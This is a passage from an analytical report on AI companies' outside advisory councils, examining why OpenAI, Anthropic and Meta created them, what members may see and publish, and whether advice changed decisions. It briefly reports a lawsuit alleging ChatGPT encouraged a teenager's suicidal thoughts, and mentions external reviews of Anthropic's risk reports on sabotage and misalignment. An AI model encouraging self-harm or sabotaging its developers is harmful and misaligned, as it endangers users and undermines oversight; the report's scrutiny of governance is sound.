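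The lack of professional advocates probably matters more than the lack of philosophers. An advocate has colleagues and supporters who expect public criticism when a company behaves badly, and can lose their support by staying quiet. An economist or a former senator faces less of that pressure. The advocates on Axon's ethics board worked with the company for years and took part in detailed reports on its products before they resigned. Their record counts against the objection, which companies may raise, that advocates make poor advisers because they arrive with their minds made up.

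### How narrow are the subjects?

Some of the newer councils cover broad subjects, and the claim that councils now cover a single policy area relies mostly on the contrast with Google's council. Meta's group could advise on the company's whole AI strategy. Anthropic's economic council covers labour markets, growth and what Anthropic calls "broader socioeconomic systems". OpenAI planned to extend its Frontier Risk Council from cyber security to other dangerous capabilities, which could give it one of the widest subjects of any body in this comparison.

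The newer councils differ from the older boards more in the kind of question they consider than in the breadth of their subjects. Axon's board considered whether the company should sell certain products at all, such as face matching or a drone with a Taser. Anthropic's national security council looks for useful applications in a line of business the company has already chosen. OpenAI's well-being council discusses which guardrails ChatGPT needs and how it should behave in sensitive situations. The tasks that OpenAI has described do not include considering whether teenagers should have a chatbot to confide in, although that is an obvious question for the same experts.

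Councils still face moral questions when their names don't mention ethics. OpenAI wanted its experts to help "define and measure well-being", and some of their first discussions were about what well-being is. Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity. Some think a life goes well if it feels good, and others think it goes well if the person gets what they want. A third group thinks certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

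The choice could affect the product. A lonely man might chat with ChatGPT every evening, enjoy it, and gradually stop calling his friends. On the first view he may be doing well, and on the third he is probably doing badly. Psychologists have good questionnaires for mood, life satisfaction and loneliness, but OpenAI cannot determine from the data which of these to care about most. The council's researchers are surely aware of the problem. Still, a philosopher would have fit naturally in the group, and adding one would have been easy for OpenAI.

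The Frontier Risk Council would face a similar difficulty, because the same knowledge often helps people defend computer systems and break into them. Security experts can estimate how much a new model would help attackers and defenders, but their experience does not settle how much danger to the public is acceptable for the sake of better defences.

### What a narrow council gains and loses

The main advantage of specialists is that they give advice product teams can use. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who works on suicide prevention. Whiteside recommends that a chatbot first work out how urgent the situation is. If someone is in acute crisis, it should aim to get them through the next ten minutes and connect them to a crisis line. It should keep repeating that it is a machine. It should never give information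 about suicide methods, because limiting access to methods is among the most effective forms of prevention.

An engineer could start working on that advice right away. A general principle such as "protect vulnerable users" would have helped much less, and most ethicists don't know enough about suicidal crises to work out the details from it.

Neither Whiteside nor any other suicide prevention specialist is on OpenAI's council. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported criticism of this gap, which stood out because a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. A month before the launch, more than forty experts had called for people with experience in suicide prevention to be involved. Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people who have lived through suicidal crises also wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies. It welcomed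 OpenAI's new safeguards but called them "not nearly enough", and asked developers to draw on decades of suicide prevention research.

OpenAI answered that it also works with others, including the Global Physician Network, which has specialists in crisis intervention. This is a fair reply as far as testing ChatGPT goes, and the network may even be the better place for such expertise. But OpenAI also wanted the council to help set priorities, and no council member has suicide prevention as their main subject.

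Other councils have similar gaps. Anthropic's economists can estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, but they have no special authority to say how many lost jobs would be acceptable, and as a group they do not represent the affected workers. Many members of the national security council have used government intelligence, but the council seems to have nobody whose main job is to defend the people governments watch. Specialists can raise these concerns themselves, and good ones often do, but whether they do depends on their interests rather than on the council's design.

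ChatGPT and Claude could both affect people's jobs and mental health, but among the councils compared here, the one that covers mental health is OpenAI's and the one that covers the economy is Anthropic's. None of the councils has the stated task of asking whether its company should build a more powerful model, or whether the benefits of AI justify the risks that the companies themselves describe. OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council might come closest if the company widened the council's subject as planned.

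A broad remit would not guarantee that anyone asked these questions. Google's council had the broadest remit and never met. DeepMind's reviewers started with an app for kidney patients and went on to ask whether Alphabet could make DeepMind break its promises. They asked this because they could choose their own agenda and because some of them had backgrounds in politics and public service, which inclined them toward such questions. A narrow council with similar freedom and a few members from outside its field could ask them too.

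Companies can also hire people to think about general questions. Anthropic has had philosophers on its staff for years, including Amanda Askell, who has worked on Claude's character. OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar as head of ethics in August 2025, two months before it introduced the well-being council. Unlike most outside advisers, an employee can follow a product from the first plans to its release, but is less free than they are to criticise the company in public.

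Relying on staff is risky if there are few of them. Chloe Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, cites a report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not named a replacement. If so, by August 2026 OpenAI had no dedicated ethicist on its staff or its well-being council.

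## Why do companies create these councils when they do?

Only one of the five newer councils, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, took shape under obvious legal pressure. OpenAI had announced its plan for that council three weeks before the lawsuit over a teenager's death that might seem to have prompted it. The other four councils fit better with the companies' business plans, their research or their forecasts of what new models could do. Lawsuits and regulators therefore don't explain why most of these councils were created, although legal pressure probably affected how OpenAI presented its well-being council.

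### Why timing alone is weak evidence

AI companies face so many lawsuits, official letters and new laws that almost anything they announce will come soon after one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that relevant legal events arrive at random, once a month on average. If companies chose their announcement dates at random, about 63% (1 − e⁻¹) would announce within a month after a legal event, and their councils would look like responses to legal pressure. If the events came twice a month, or if we counted any in the previous two months, the share would rise to 86%. Real legal events tend to cluster, which lowers these figures somewhat.

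The timing of a council's announcement can be misleading about why the company created it. On 16 May 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta over the protection of children on Facebook and Instagram. Six days later, Meta announced an advisory group of four technology executives and investors. A group with those members would have been a very strange response to a child protection case, and nobody seems to have interpreted it as one.

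MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry* covered OpenAI's plan for a Frontier Risk Council together with a warning from state attorneys general. But the warning was about harmful things chatbots tell their users, and the council would first address hacking.

A match in subject is therefore better evidence than a match in dates. A statement from the company or a council member about why the group exists is better still, though companies have an incentive to give flattering reasons. The best evidence would be a court filing that describes the decision to create the council, or a settlement that requires it. No such filing or settlement is publicly known for any of the five councils.

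### OpenAI's well-being council

The well-being council has the most crowded timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, dies by suicide |
| 4 August | OpenAI writes that it is convening an advisory group |
| 26 August | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 2 September | OpenAI gives the council's name and describes its role |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware warn OpenAI's board |
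| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends orders to seven companies about companion chatbots |
| Early October | The council meets in person |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 14 October | OpenAI introduces the members |
| 28 October | The two attorneys general allow OpenAI's restructuring |

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) mentioned an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction 22 days before Adam Raine's parents sued the company and more than five weeks before the FTC acted. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Because the case closely matches the council's subject, anyone who started the timeline at the lawsuit would probably conclude that it led to the council. The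 Ammon News headline *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* is accurate about the launch but misleading about where the idea came from.

In the August post, OpenAI gave its own reasons for seeking expert help. It had withdrawn an update earlier that year because the update made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It had already worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate difficult conversations. After finding these faults, OpenAI might well have wanted a standing group of psychologists even if nobody had been suing it.

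Still, OpenAI must have known by then that it could face legal trouble. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The August post therefore shows that *Raine* did not prompt the council, but it does not rule out that OpenAI was already worried about lawsuits when it started the council.

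The lawsuit may have changed how much OpenAI said about the group. On 4 August, the company gave it two sentences near the end of a post. On 2 September, a week after the parents sued, OpenAI gave the council a name and its own section in a 120-day plan for safer products. The company wrote that this work was "already underway" and that it wanted to "proactively preview" what was coming. Even if the work had already begun, the lawsuit gave OpenAI good reason to publicise it.

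The attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than the Raine family or the FTC did. According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, they have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, and they met the company's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, the same week as their letter. They told the board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that their offices would enforce safety (MLex, 2025). They also reminded OpenAI that its restructuring was subject to their review (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). OpenAI badly wanted that restructuring, so it had to take their concerns about teenagers seriously.

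OpenAI apparently had some success in reassuring officials. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported on 24 September that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, felt "encouraged" after talking to Sam Altman and seeing what OpenAI had done since the lawsuit. Three weeks later the company introduced its council, and two weeks after that it had permission to restructure. This sequence is the best reason to think the public launch was partly meant to reassure officials.

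There are two problems with treating the council as part of a bargain. First, Delaware's review had been going on for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so any council OpenAI created in that period would have coincided with it. Second, the conditions reported at the time concern a different body. Fortune (2025) describes commitments centred on the directors' Safety and Security Committee, and notes that the California agreement names only Bonta and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

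Kolter also told the reporters that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. A settlement term can therefore show that officials wanted a body to continue, but the company may have created that body earlier for other reasons.

The FTC's orders are weaker evidence. The agency used them to collect information, without accusing any company of breaking the law. It asked OpenAI and other companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, how they evaluated the safety of chatbot companions for minors and what they told parents about the risks.

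The orders were also connected to the lawsuit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Commissioner Mark Meador cited Raine's death in explaining why they were needed. The attorneys general, too, wrote to OpenAI about recent deaths. The lawsuit, the letter and the orders all preceded the launch, but they were not fully separate pressures, because all three arose partly from the same death.

SB 243 came closest to the launch, only a day apart, but it probably explains the least. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them, but it does not require a council of experts. By the time the governor signed it, OpenAI had already chosen the council's members and met with them in person, which OpenAI says happened the week before the launch. OpenAI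 could have been preparing for the bill, which had been before the legislature since the start of the year, but it could have prepared for many other bills too.

The choice of members also suggests that *Raine* and SB 243 were not the origin of the council. Both concern suicide, which is not the main subject of any council member. The members match the August description much better. OpenAI looked for more experts in psychology and psychiatry when it turned its informal consultations into a council, possibly because of the lawsuit. But if it had designed the council from scratch in response to the Raine family, it would probably have made a different first choice.

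### Anthropic's national security council

Government sales explain Anthropic's national security council better than legal pressure does. By July 2025 the company had been working with federal agencies for more than a year. US defence and intelligence organisations used Claude on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Anthropic had built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It had also just announced that Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff.

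In the same month, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department to build prototypes. Such agreements are exempt from many of the usual government purchasing rules so that the department can try new technology quickly. The department could spend up to $200 million under this one. On 12 August Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, and on 27 August it announced the council.

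The dates around Anthropic's council, unlike those around OpenAI's, come with a clear statement from the company. Anthropic (2025) wanted the members' help with partnerships and expected to appoint more of them as its work with public institutions advanced. This plan fairly openly ties the council's purpose to gaining and working with government partners.

The members' backgrounds also fit this purpose. According to the biographies in Intelligence Community News, Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, has expertise in how the military buys equipment. Jon Tester, a former senator, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby each ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for Livermore. Tom's Hardware concluded at the time that Anthropic was using the council to secure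 its place in a lucrative market.

Anthropic also wanted the members to help develop standards for responsible use. Someone who has run the nuclear security agency knows which questions about weapons a chatbot should refuse to answer, and few people who understand those risks would lack useful contacts in government. But the announcement put applications and partnerships first.

The defence agreement cannot explain the council on its own. The Pentagon office that made the awards gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling on the same day (CDAO, 2025), and none of them is known to have launched a similar council that summer. They may have had less need of one. OpenAI already had Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, on its board, and in November 2026 it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, as a senior counselor on national security. Companies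 can get advice from former officials without a council, so the sales explanation accounts better for why Anthropic wanted such people than for why it put them in a council.

No comparable lawsuit or investigation prompted Anthropic's decision. In August 2025 Anthropic was pursuing the government's business, and there is no sign that officials had asked for a council, though a large customer could be called a source of pressure. Anthropic's government business has since spread well beyond defence. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the number of federal, state and local organisations using Claude at about 500. That was a month after a court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company from military contracts, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

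### Meta's group and Anthropic's economists

Meta created its advisory group while it was spending heavily on AI. In April 2024 the company released its Llama 3 models and put its AI assistant into more of its apps. Later that month it raised its planned capital spending for the year to $35–40 billion. Mark Zuckerberg warned investors that the new AI products would take years to become profitable, and the share price fell by more than 10% in a day. Meta announced the group four weeks later.

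People who have run Stripe, Shopify and GitHub are an obvious choice for advice on turning expensive technology into products, and investors respect them. Meta may have wanted their advice, to reassure investors, or both, and the dates don't show which. Either way, it was probably thinking of shareholders and business partners rather than judges or regulators.

Anthropic announced its economic council in April 2025 to support its Economic Index, a research project based on data from Claude whose first report had come out that February. No relevant lawsuit or regulatory action seems to have preceded the council. It also predates the argument over chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, which he gave a month after the launch. Anthropic may have expected its products to become unpopular with workers and wanted economists on its side early,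 but it would have needed economists to interpret the data anyway.

### The Frontier Risk Council

OpenAI said it planned to set up the Frontier Risk Council because its models were quickly getting better at hacking, an unusually specific reason. The company tests this partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. The later model was built for long programming tasks, so some of the jump may reflect that specialization rather than three months of general progress.

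OpenAI decided to plan as if each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level could write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or substantially help with a complex, stealthy break-in. The council's subject matches this concern almost exactly.

Some forms of the risk were less urgent than others. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that defenders could catch brute-force attacks fairly easily when the attacks depended on a model running for a long time. But a company that tells the public its next products may be dangerous also has to show that it is responding. OpenAI announced the council together with a programme to give trusted defenders access to stronger tools, and with Aardvark, an AI agent that finds and fixes flaws in software. The forecast and the need to reassure the public would each explain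 why OpenAI announced the council when it did, so the two motives can't be told apart by timing. It does seem clear that neither a court nor a regulator had to force OpenAI to act.

### A protest by mathematicians in 2026

A recent case from outside the five councils fits the claim about legal pressure even less well. In September 2026, nine mathematicians and physicists formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI had asked some of them about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that could advise any AI company.

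OpenAI and one of the members give different accounts of what prompted the approach. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a new internal model that the company began training on 28 August solved more than 100 long-standing open problems and the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians, who began discussing how to prepare the field for what was coming.

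Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the "original impetus" for the group was OpenAI's response to a protest by mathematicians. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration about AI (Tao, 2026). Many mathematicians thought that AI companies were releasing major results with poor scholarship and little effort to explain them, and nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by the time Hairer wrote.

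The two accounts are compatible, because the protest was about how the model's rapid progress was affecting mathematics. Hairer's account is more useful as evidence because it comes from a member who had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. It is also the only statement by a member that directly attributes one of these recent groups to outside pressure, which in this case came from a profession rather than a court.

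### Who put pressure on companies then and now?

In 2018 and 2019, the pressure on companies came mostly from employees and civil society. Google's council followed the staff revolt over Project Maven, and civil rights groups objected to Axon's board from its first meeting. Courts, regulators and government customers are more visible in the recent timelines, so the usual contrast between the two periods is partly right.

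Legal pressure and government customers do not clearly separate the newer councils from the older boards. The Information Commissioner was investigating the Royal Free's work with DeepMind while DeepMind's health reviewers were writing their first report. Axon sold to the police, so government customers were central to its business long before Anthropic sought business from the Pentagon. Of the five newer councils, one faced strong legal pressure around its launch, another had a government market behind it, and the other three fit neither pattern.

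Staff continued to protest. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection if they warned the public about the risks of AI. None of the newer councils deals with that request.

A better explanation may be that companies seek outside advisers when they need something from a particular group. Google needed its engineers to keep working on AI. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to approve its restructuring, and later wanted mathematicians to trust its proofs. Anthropic wanted government agencies to buy Claude. This would explain why the pressure now comes so often from courts and officials, who have more power over AI companies than they had in 2018. It would also explain why a protest by mathematicians could still get a response from OpenAI within ten days.

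## What may the councils see, say and publish?

OpenAI has disclosed a fair amount about what its well-being council discusses, but very little about the terms on which the members serve. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed when it introduced the members in October 2025.

| Term | What the announcement disclosed |
|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI chose the members |
| Removal | Undisclosed |
| Length of service | Undisclosed |
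| Pay | Undisclosed |
| Confidentiality | Undisclosed |
| Access to staff | Members meet the teams they advise |
| Access to data and unreleased products | Mostly undisclosed, but some members advised on parental controls before their release |
| Meetings | Regular check-ins and recurring meetings, frequency undisclosed |
| Control of the agenda | Undisclosed |
| Right to publish | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's duty to answer advice | Undisclosed |

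OpenAI may still have terms with the members that it hasn't disclosed. It probably asks for confidentiality from people who see its features early, and it may well pay them. Most of the original members were academics, and universities usually require their staff to declare paid outside work, so those declarations could reveal some details.

Paying advisers can help or harm their advice. DeepMind's health reviewers found that they couldn't keep up serious work unpaid, but an adviser who relies on a fee has a reason not to annoy the company. OpenAI's list of members had shrunk from eight to six by June 2026, and without published rules on removal and length of service, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether two people resigned, finished a fixed term or were removed.

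At launch the council had met only once. According to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, that meeting introduced the advisers to the teams working on ChatGPT and on Sora, OpenAI's video generator. What members can learn from later meetings depends on what they may examine. A psychologist who sees a presentation about distressed users can question the company's reasoning, but would need to see test results or anonymised conversations to check whether the presentation is accurate.

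OpenAI's plans for the Frontier Risk Council sounded more hands-on, with lessons from the council set to "directly inform our evaluations and safeguards". But the announcement didn't give the terms on which members would serve, and a general promise to use their lessons commits OpenAI to much less than a duty to answer each recommendation would.

Anthropic plans to add members to its national security council, as New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* also reported. New partnerships may require new expertise, but the plan means that Anthropic controls the council's size and could dilute a critic's influence by adding members. Members' pay and confidentiality terms may be in private contracts. US securities rules require companies to disclose directors' pay, but usually not the pay of advisers without a vote, so even a thorough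 prospectus could omit what council members earn.

OpenAI's silence on these points doesn't show what terms apply to Meta's group or Anthropic's economic council. Korinek was at least free to describe the economists' tasks in a University of Virginia article.

### What does it mean for OpenAI to remain responsible?

OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, which means it could release a feature even if every member of the well-being council opposed it.

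The statement also limits OpenAI a little, because the company cannot fairly blame the experts it consulted if a product harms someone. This protects the members, who would be unwise to accept responsibility for software they neither build nor control.

The statement includes no promise to explain decisions. Suppose the council advised against a new feature and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI would be responsible for the release, but parents and regulators might never learn of the council's objection, so they wouldn't know to ask why OpenAI had overruled it.

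A company can keep the final say and still be required to answer its advisers publicly. Meta already does this for its Oversight Board's policy recommendations. Having to answer every passing remark would be a nuisance and might lead a company to ask for less advice. Limiting the requirement to written recommendations from the whole council would avoid most of that problem.

### Do the newer councils publish?

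Axon's and DeepMind Health's panels both published detailed reports. The usual claim that the newer councils don't publish is harder to establish.

The most prominent accounts of the well-being council's work come from OpenAI rather than the council. The company described the council's help with parental controls and promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work". These posts are useful, but OpenAI decides which advice to mention, and readers cannot tell what else the experts recommended or whether they disagreed.

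These accounts can also make the advice look more collective than it was. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported that the council had given feedback on parental controls, but OpenAI itself mentioned only consulting individual members. Members who answer a company's questions separately haven't agreed on a shared position, and there may be no minutes or joint opinion to publish.

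Some of the council's later advice reached the public through the press instead. Members may also have written about their work in a journal or on a university website, where few people would notice. The newer councils plausibly publish rarely, but there is much better evidence about how OpenAI reports advice than about everything the members of five councils have written.

### OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission

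One group of outside advisers to OpenAI did publish. In April 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure, it set up a temporary commission on the future of its nonprofit. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led the commission. The other members were Dolores Huerta, a labour and civil rights activist; Monica Lozano, a former media executive; Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser; and Robert Ross, who later joined the well-being council.

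The commission's preliminary report was due within 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI's board would use the commission's input to shape the nonprofit well before the end of the year.

In its report that July, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) described three months of work with more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It wrote that OpenAI had given it "unfettered access" to the company's most senior AI researchers, and that the commission had initiated every engagement itself.

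The report's best-known conclusion was that a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI. This was easy for the company to accept because it had announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The commission also made more demanding recommendations. It wanted a fair valuation of assets transferred to the nonprofit, strong conflict-of-interest rules and continuing oversight by the two state attorneys general. It also wanted someone independent to publish a report card a year later on how well OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises.

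The commission had a right to publish, but much of its report was gently worded. It told the board it trusted that OpenAI's commitment to its mission "runs deep". It also reported that some communities were sceptical of the commission itself, because many earlier consultations had changed nothing for them.

The commission could publish easily because it was gathering views on philanthropy and a nonprofit's governance, and had little need to discuss unreleased products, security flaws or users' private conversations. A consultation with 500 people would also have been hard to keep secret. Because the commission was temporary, its members had less of a working relationship to protect.

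The commission's public report shows that OpenAI has let outside advisers publish, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would let a group of psychologists publish a critical report on ChatGPT. Ross, who served on both the commission and the well-being council, signed the commission's report. OpenAI announced no similar right to publish for council members.

The commission's recommendations were not binding, as Newsday noted. When the report was published, OpenAI's board called the findings independent and the contributions "valuable input", but did not respond to the proposals individually. The commission had asked that people who gave their views be able to trace how those views had changed the nonprofit's actions, or learn why they had not. Because the report is public, anyone can at least compare the recommendations with what the nonprofit does.

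### What could METR see and publish at Anthropic?

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Unlike an advisory council, it mainly investigates a company's models and practices and publishes its conclusions. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 is still a useful comparison because it shows how much an AI company can let outsiders see and say.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*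 (2026) adds that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

The evaluators wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

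METR also published criticism. In August, Anthropic released a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

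Access to the private version of the August report made a particular difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. A council that hears only a company's prepared presentation would have trouble noticing such an omission.

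The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

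The formal terms of earlier reviews were less generous. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they produced for METR, that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. In the arrangement it announced in October, Anthropic gave up the power to block publication. InternetUA reports that Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In November, METR described a broader right to redact, covering "any non-public information".

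Jurkovic and colleagues had weaker formal rights than the November team, but their review was published in full, while the November review lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The November team had much deeper access and had seen far more that would be useful to a competitor, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness unless one also knows what the reviewers saw.

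Most council members have other jobs and couldn't spend eleven weeks at a company, but some of METR's terms would take almost none of their time. For example, a council could have the right to disclose that the company removed material from the council's report, and whether the council's conclusions depended on that material. Companies could also apply to councils a rule from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's announcement of its well-being council included no such rule for members.

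### How much has to stay confidential?

There are good reasons to keep some advice private, and the best is probably candour. An adviser who thinks a feature will hurt some teenagers may say so more bluntly in private than in a document that journalists will read. The company's staff may also be more willing to admit that a safeguard isn't working.

Security is another reason for secrecy, especially for the Frontier Risk Council. Publishing a detailed discussion of which attacks a new model makes easier, and which safeguards fail to stop them, would help attackers. Similar concerns apply to Anthropic's national security council if it discusses sensitive government work. The government may insist on secrecy even if Anthropic is willing to publish.

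If every comment advisers made on an unreleased product became public, competitors would learn the company's plans, and the company would probably show its advisers less. Early access is valuable because a feature is much easier to change before it is finished.

Confidentiality also protects companies from embarrassment and lawsuits, which is a weaker reason for the public to accept it. If a company ignored a well-being expert's written warning about a danger, that warning could help an injured user in court. A US court can usually order a company to hand over documents despite a promise of confidentiality, but the user's lawyers first have to suspect that the documents exist. The company therefore has a motive to keep the advice secret, or to take it by phone, even when publishing it would endanger nobody.

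Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to details, so a company could still publish a short annual summary. To use invented figures, it might report that its council met five times and made twelve recommendations, of which the company accepted nine and rejected three. This would show the public that the council was active and that the company sometimes disagreed with it, while revealing almost nothing to competitors. Journalists could then ask about the three rejections.

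METR (2026) had already done something similar in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR counted five redactions and described the reason for each. Four were meant to protect intellectual property, although METR thought one of these really covered another kind of commercially sensitive information. The fifth was for public safety. METR judged that revealing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers could therefore learn that an outsider had seen the passages and found the secrecy mostly reasonable, without seeing the passages themselves.

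The US Food and Drug Administration has long held meetings of its outside advisory committees in public, closing the parts that deal with trade secrets. The law pushes the agency towards openness, and no comparable law covers a private company's council. Still, the example shows that experts can give frank advice about unreleased products in public.

A bare count of accepted and rejected recommendations has weaknesses. A company could raise its acceptance rate by asking for advice on trivial matters, and council members could soften their recommendations to avoid rejections. With only a few recommendations a year, people might also guess which product a rejection was about. It would help to separate major recommendations from minor ones, delay publication until the products are out and let the council write the summary itself.

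Even a good summary would leave outsiders relying on the experts' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. The essay is about the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify, so a trusted expert's approval is a poor substitute for evidence that other experts can criticise.

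This is a serious objection to relying on summaries alone, and it applies in part to mental health. Psychologists disagree about how much harm technology does to teenagers, so it would help to know which evidence persuaded a council as well as what it recommended. OpenAI could publish the anonymised test results behind a major safeguard while keeping the council's discussion private. That would protect most of the candour and let outside researchers check whether the advice was sound.

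## Have the newer councils changed any company decision?

The newer councils have probably changed some product details, but it is hard to show that any of them reversed a major decision. The strongest candidate for a reversal is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. The company's well-being council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and OpenAI shelved it in March. But OpenAI had told the council that it would go ahead anyway, and the company later had technical and commercial reasons to stop.

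### What would count as proof?

A council influences a decision when the company does something it would not have done without the advice. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any claim of influence has to rest on evidence of four things:

- what the company planned before it got the advice;
- what the council advised;
- what the company then decided;
- what else could explain the decision.

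With evidence on the first three points, we can tell whether a company changed course after hearing from its council. We need the fourth to judge how much credit the council deserves. Even good evidence on all four can leave the council's influence in doubt, because it may reveal other causes.

The table grades the main cases. The last row covers AGMAI, the mathematicians' group, which is a useful comparison because it publishes its advice, though it is not one of the five newer councils.

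| Decision | Earlier plan | Advice | Later decision | Other causes | Did the advisers make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves erotica in ChatGPT | Public | Known from press reports | Public | Many | Possibly |
| OpenAI designs parental controls | Mostly unknown | Known only from OpenAI's short description | Public | Lawsuits and pressure from officials | Probably, on details |
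| OpenAI introduces age prediction | Mostly unknown | Unclear | Public | Lawsuits | Unclear |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Public | Unclear | Public | Its existing policy | Unclear |
| OpenAI releases mathematical results | Partly known | Public | Public | A protest by mathematicians | Probably, on the manner of release |

### OpenAI's "adult mode"

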